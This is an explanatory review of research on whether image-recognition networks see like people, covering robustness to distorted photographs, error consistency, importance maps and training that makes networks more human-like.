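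The distinction between competence and performance still matters here for choosing a repair, although a network's hidden ability doesn't help patients until someone makes that repair. If the network encodes the signs of a tumour but gives them too little weight, retraining its last layer may be enough. If its threshold is too high, lowering it will catch more tumours but also cause more false alarms. If the scan never contained the signs, the hospital needs a better scanner.

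The answer key also needs scrutiny when it records an opinion. A patient may have cancer even if one radiologist marked her mammogram as clear, so a network that flags it may be right. Checking such cases against later diagnoses can show whether it was, which the radiologist's reading alone can't do.

Whether a test is fair also depends on its purpose. Cowley and colleagues observe that drivers find pedestrians partly by knowing where people are likely to step into the road, and sometimes miss them because their attention is elsewhere. A scientist comparing human and machine eyesight should try to remove both influences. A regulator deciding whether a car may drive itself should leave them in, because both affect the driver the car would replace.

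## Do models that see less like people perform worse?

Someone who buys a vision system mostly wants right answers, and has reason to care whether it sees like a person only if that is related to how often it is right. If models that use cues people don't use fail as soon as conditions change, then likeness to human vision is a mark of quality. Researchers have mostly tested this with damaged photographs, where people once had their clearest lead over models.

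### How the lead on damaged photographs changed hands

In 2018, seeing like a person still seemed linked to recognising objects well in damaged photographs. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, collected 82,880 answers from people naming objects in photographs altered in twelve ways, and compared them with those of three well-known networks. People and networks did about equally well on greyscale and falsely coloured photographs. People did slightly better at low contrast and much better with noise, blur or rotation.

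As the pictures got worse, the networks also drifted towards a few answers, while people kept spreading theirs fairly evenly across the test's 16 categories. This spread can be measured as response entropy, which is 4 bits for an observer who uses all 16 answers equally often and 0 for one who always gives the same answer. With strong noise, ResNet-152 called almost everything a bottle. This may partly reflect a bad threshold for "bottle" rather than a loss of information. The team tried to even out the answers by drawing them at random according to the network's scores, and accuracy fell sharply. But random draws lower accuracy anyway, so this doesn't show whether a simple correction for the bias towards "bottle" would have helped.

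They then trained networks on damaged photographs from the start. Even in 2018, a network trained on one kind of damage beat people on that kind. But one trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, did no better than chance on uniform noise, which shifts the brightness of every pixel by a random amount. The two kinds of noise look much alike to people.

By 2021 the largest models no longer needed this special training. Geirhos and colleagues compared 52 models and found that a vision transformer trained on 14 million images was more accurate than people on average across all 17 kinds of altered image. Noisy Student, a convolutional network trained on 300 million images, beat people by a wide margin. The amount of training data had a larger effect than the design of the network.

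Noisy Student and CLIP learned from a similar number of pictures, 400 million in CLIP's case, and both coped well with the altered images. Only CLIP's errors came fairly close to people's, so a model can become robust without becoming much more human-like. It is unclear why CLIP differs. Training a ResNet-50 on ImageNet's 1.3 million images, relabelled with CLIP's answers, brought no strong improvement on any measure. A version of CLIP built around a ResNet-50 did badly on the altered images, so learning from captions isn't enough by itself.

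Accuracy and likeness to people conflict partly because of how researchers define likeness. The 2021 benchmark uses three measures, and one of them is the squared difference between a model's accuracy and people's. If people are right on 70% of a set, models that are right on 95% and 45% count as equally unlike them. Once a model is more accurate than people, any further gain in accuracy makes it less human-like on this measure. The other two measures compare answers image by image. *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023) gives a table of models in which each of the three measures produces a different ranking, so whether better models are less human-like can depend on the measure.

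### Six distortions that are rare on the web

The progress of 2021 might have had a dull explanation. Collections of hundreds of millions of web images contain plenty of noisy, blurred and badly compressed pictures, so the new models may have trained on the damage, much as the special networks of 2018 did. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, therefore designed six distortions that hardly ever occur online, each at five strengths. (LAION is a public collection of web images, which many large models train on.)

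They applied these to photographs of 16 kinds of object and tested 58 vision models, as well as the vision-language models GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Nineteen people gave 11,400 answers in a laboratory. The participants saw each picture for 2.5 seconds, compared with 200 milliseconds in the earlier studies, and then clicked on an icon. The table gives accuracy averaged over the five strengths. "Best classifier" means the best of the 16 image classifiers with a full set of published scores, and which model that is changes from row to row.

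| Distortion | Average person | Best person | Best classifier | GPT-4o | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic (each tile replaced by a photograph of similar colour) | 50.8% | 58.0% | 53.6% | 42.8% | 28.0% |
| Vertical lines (the picture redrawn in short strokes) | 43.6% | 55.3% | 58.2% | 45.4% | 18.8% |
| Glitched (regions shifted sideways, colours displaced) | 71.0% | 78.7% | 78.2% | 65.1% | 20.8% |
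| Luminance checkerboard (squares alternately lightened and darkened) | 53.1% | 63.4% | 98.6% | 80.1% | 23.4% |
| Geometric shapes (150 to 1,000 figures laid over the picture) | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% | 54.2% | 21.2% |
| Stickers (100 to 1,200 scraps of other photographs laid over it) | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% | 36.5% | 7.0% |

The best single model, a large one called EVA, averaged 67.5% over all six distortions. The average person reached 47.0% and the best people 55.2%.

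That lead comes entirely from the last three of the six distortions, where EVA averages 77.2% and the best people 46.5%. On the first three (mosaics, strokes and glitches), the best people average 64.0%, and no classifier in the table's source does better than 63.3%. Each person worked on only two distortions, so the "best person" is the best of about six. This favours the classifiers a little, but not enough to explain a gap of 40 points.

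The shapes and stickers cover more than 60% of the object at the lowest strength and more than 90% at the highest. Li and colleagues suspect that models use the background visible in the gaps. A classifier that detects water between the stickers can answer "boat" without recognising the boat itself. That answer is correct and based on the picture, but it doesn't show that the model can recognise a mostly hidden boat. The researchers did not test whether the models recognised the objects or relied on the background.

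They also suggest that practice helped. EVA's training hid parts of pictures and made the model fill them in, which resembles seeing past stickers. Practice can't be the whole reason, because BEiT, another model trained to fill in hidden parts, scored 43.8% with stickers and only 11.8% with geometric shapes. The checkerboard results are harder to explain by background or practice, since the checkerboard puts nothing over the object. There the classifiers seem to have used more of the information in the picture than people did.

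To check that the hardest pictures could be solved, Li and colleagues trained a large transformer on 336,000 images with the same distortions. Its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics, from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines and from 24.6% to 67.4% on stickers. The pictures therefore contained far more information about the object than people or ordinary models had used. Li and colleagues assume that the retrained transformer found cues that people don't use.

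Li and colleagues conclude that generalisation has gone through a "paradigm shift", in which models now match or outperform people and a higher score points to vision that is less like ours.

Their accuracy figures support the first half of this claim well. The second half rests on error consistency (κ), which reached about 0.4 at most between models and people. That is about the same range as in 2021, so the new models had not become more human-like, but this doesn't show that they had become less so. Each person saw a different set of images, so the study has no κ between two people, and we can't tell how far 0.4 is from human agreement on these pictures. Unequal accuracy also puts a low ceiling on κ where the models did best. On the checkerboard, κ between EVA and the average person could reach only about 0.06.

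The classifiers may also have benefited from familiarity with ImageNet, the source of the photographs. All 16 had trained on other ImageNet photographs, with similar lighting, framing and backgrounds, while the people had 90 practice pictures. GPT-4o, which just answered a written prompt, was behind the average person on mosaics and glitches, slightly ahead on vertical lines and well ahead on the checkerboard and the shapes. So the models' advantage on those last two probably isn't just familiarity with ImageNet, though GPT-4o may have trained on such photographs as well. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro were both current in 2024.

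The distortions are also deliberately unnatural, so they are a good test of how a model handles unfamiliar images. But a model's performance on a mosaic of unrelated photographs is a poor guide to its performance in fog or with a dirty lens.

### Where people and networks look

Two observers can make similar errors for different reasons. In *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) therefore measured likeness by comparing which parts of a photograph matter to each observer.

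The human answers came from two online games. One player uncovers parts of a picture and a partner tries to name the object as early as possible, which gives the first player a reason to start with the most informative parts. People mostly chose parts of the face for animals and the working part for tools, such as the blade of a shovel. For the networks, the researchers calculated how strongly a small change in each pixel would affect the network's answer. They then correlated the human and machine maps for each picture and divided the result by 0.66, the correlation between two halves of the human group. A score of 100% would mean that a network agreed with people as well as people agreed with one another.

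None of the 84 networks came near that. DenseNet-121 scored highest for agreement with people in the larger game, at 38%. Among more accurate networks, agreement declined as accuracy increased. ConvNeXt, the most accurate network on ImageNet at 85.8%, scored 22% for agreement with people. BagNet-33, which works only from small patches, also scored 22%, with an accuracy of 63%. The smaller game showed a similar trade-off.

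These percentages need careful interpretation. As a baseline, the researchers used one average human map for every picture, which mostly marks the centre. Only 42 of the 84 networks agreed with people better than this baseline did. The machine maps are also an indirect measure. Wichmann and Geirhos think that such maps don't yet explain well enough what a network has learned. If newer designs merely produce noisier maps, that would look like a change of strategy.

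In a further experiment that did not use the networks' maps, Fel and colleagues showed 199 people photographs in which between 1% and 100% of the important pixels were visible. People had 550 milliseconds to decide whether each picture contained an animal. The networks did the same task, and the researchers compared how quickly accuracy rose for people and for networks as more of the object became visible. Again, the more accurate networks were less like people, and BagNet-33 was the most like people. This makes it less likely that noisy maps produced the trade-off.

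Fel and colleagues conclude that larger networks and training sets have improved performance on ImageNet but made networks worse models of human vision. They suggest that networks may have become better than people at the task, or better at exploiting shortcuts in ImageNet. ImageNet's labels are too unreliable to determine which explanation is right.

### How difficult the picture is for people

Studies that pool mild and severe damage can hide a relation that changes from one to the other. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, went back to the 2021 images and sorted their 65 alterations by how hard people found them, whatever the alteration looked like. Their score is

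Δ = (average result on altered images − average result on unaltered images) ÷ spread of results on unaltered images

where each result is an accuracy p converted to ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), a scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%. If people fall from 95% to 75%, the average drops from 2.9 to 1.1. With a spread of 0.4 among unaltered images, Δ would be about −4.6. A statistical procedure then split the alterations into four groups: about as easy as the originals, moderately hard, very hard, and so hard that people only guessed. Xu and colleagues left out the last group, because observers who can't make out anything have no strategies to compare.

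They measured likeness by averaging κ with how often two observers give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They divided the result by the same average for pairs of people, and compared 31 models.

On moderately hard pictures, the vision transformers were among the most accurate models and the least like people. Convolutional networks and vision-language models such as CLIP were more like people. On very hard pictures, the convolutional networks' errors bore almost no resemblance to people's, while the transformers were as much like people as the vision-language models were. In both groups of pictures, two people agreed with each other more than any model agreed with a person.

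The ceiling on κ puts the transformers at a disadvantage on the moderately hard pictures, but it probably isn't the only reason they rank low. With mild noise, they also gave the same wrong answers as people less often than the convolutional networks did, on a measure that counts only images that both observers get wrong. The result for the very hard pictures is less informative than it looks. A network reduced to guessing can't share anyone's errors more often than chance, so its low likeness to people adds little to what its low accuracy already shows.

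The comparison of model designs is rough because only four people saw each kind of alteration, the models differ in training as well as design, and the transformer group includes an EfficientNet, which is a convolutional network.

### Making a model more human-like on purpose

The evidence so far is correlational, and it comes from models that also differ in size, design and training data. To find out whether similarity to human vision itself improves performance, researchers need to vary that similarity while keeping as much else as possible the same.

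Training on repainted photographs had seemed to provide such a case. It makes networks follow shape more often, as people do, and cope better with noise and blur, so many researchers assumed that the first change caused the second. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, pointed out that repainting also exposes a network to a wide variety of surfaces, which could help it cope even if it didn't follow shape more often. To separate the two explanations, they used edge maps, black-and-white images that keep only a photograph's contours and so teach shape without that variety.

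They trained versions of ResNet-18 on 20 ImageNet categories, first on the special pictures and then on both those and ordinary photographs. For the last row of the table, they also randomly changed some of the network's internal statistics during training so that it would rely less on surface style.

| Special training pictures | Shape answers on 400 conflict images | Accuracy after a 4 × 4 shuffle |
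|---|---|---|
| None (photographs only) | 63 | 67.2% |
| Repainted photographs | 144 | 38.5% |
| Edge maps | 155 | 34.1% |
| Edge maps, with randomised style | 193 | 28.4% |

Training on edge maps made the networks rely on shape at least as much as training on repainted images did, by both measures. The two kinds of network were equally accurate on ordinary photographs, but only repainting made them considerably better at handling common damage such as blur. Edge maps brought no consistent gain. The most robust network was trained on images that were half ordinary photograph and half repainted edge map, which greatly reduced its shape bias. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that the variety of styles produces the robustness and that shape bias is a by-product.

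They also took a network trained only on ordinary photographs and used repainted or damaged pictures to adjust only the scaling and shifting of its internal signals. This raised its shape bias or its robustness considerably. The network must already have had the necessary features but given them too little weight. Earlier experiments that retrained the last layer suggested the same about outlines.

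Among five ResNet-50s in the 2021 comparison, the networks that were more human-like by a popular measure were less reliable. The five differed in how strongly their training had protected them against adversarial changes. Those with stronger protection relied more on shape, as people do, and the most protected did so more than nearly every other model. They also coped worse with ordinary image damage. Rotating the picture by 90 degrees, for example, cut accuracy by 50%.

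Fel and colleagues supply the best case on the other side. Their "neural harmonizer" is a way of training in which a network has to name the object and also find the same parts of the picture important as people do:

total error = error in naming + λ × difference between the importance maps + a penalty on large weights

The number λ sets how much agreement with people counts. The program compares the maps at several levels of blur, so a network isn't penalized for being a few pixels off. It also puts both maps on a common scale and ignores the regions that matter less than average.

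Training a vision transformer in this way raised its agreement with people from 28.7% to 72.6% and improved its accuracy on ImageNet by 4%. A ResNet-50 and a VGG-16 also improved on both measures, while EfficientNet-B0 gained much agreement but hardly any accuracy. The gains in agreement are unsurprising, since the training rewards agreement on the maps. It is more impressive that the harmonised networks, especially the transformer, also became more like people in the experiment with partly visible animals, even though the training had not rewarded this.

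To check whether the gain in accuracy came from other changes in the training recipe, the researchers trained networks with the same recipe but without the human maps. These did no better than the published versions. The researchers describe this check for ResNet-50 and VGG-16, but not for the transformer, which had the most striking gain. They measured accuracy on intact ImageNet photographs, so it is unclear whether a harmonised network would handle stickers and mosaics better.

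These results are compatible because "human-like" covers several things. People follow an object's outline when its texture contradicts it, but they do so in pictures that nobody sees in daily life. Looking at an animal's face rather than the surrounding grass is useful in nearly every photograph of an animal, so it is unsurprising that only this second kind of likeness led to better answers.

### Which tasks reward human-like vision

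Accuracy and similarity to people rise together most clearly while models are still less accurate than people, as on the sketches and silhouettes in the 2021 study. This is partly because of the ceiling on κ, but also because a model can't get better at silhouettes without learning to use the outline, which is the cue people use.

A model can outperform people when a picture retains information that they don't use, and it would do worse if it shared all their habits. In the strongest example, the checkerboard pictures, people were right about half the time, so the classifiers couldn't have reached 98.6% by making the same errors. Noisy Student shows that a model can outperform people on pictures with many kinds of damage.

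Wichmann and Geirhos distinguish networks that model human vision from those used as scientific tools, such as a program that sharpens microscope images. A tool only has to give correct results, so it doesn't matter whether it sees like people.

The best practical argument for human-like vision has been that people cope well with surprises. Geirhos and colleagues gave the example in 2018 of people at a carnival parade, who recognise things through a shower of confetti even if they have never seen one before. A driverless car ought to cope with surprises too, and its training can't include them all. At the time, the human way of seeing was the only one known to manage this. Results on LAION-C weaken the argument for the largest models, because EVA handled strange distortions better than people did, although its errors were no closer to theirs than those of earlier models. The argument still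 holds for a network like ResNet-50, which was trained only on ImageNet's ordinary photographs and averaged 19.9% on the same pictures.
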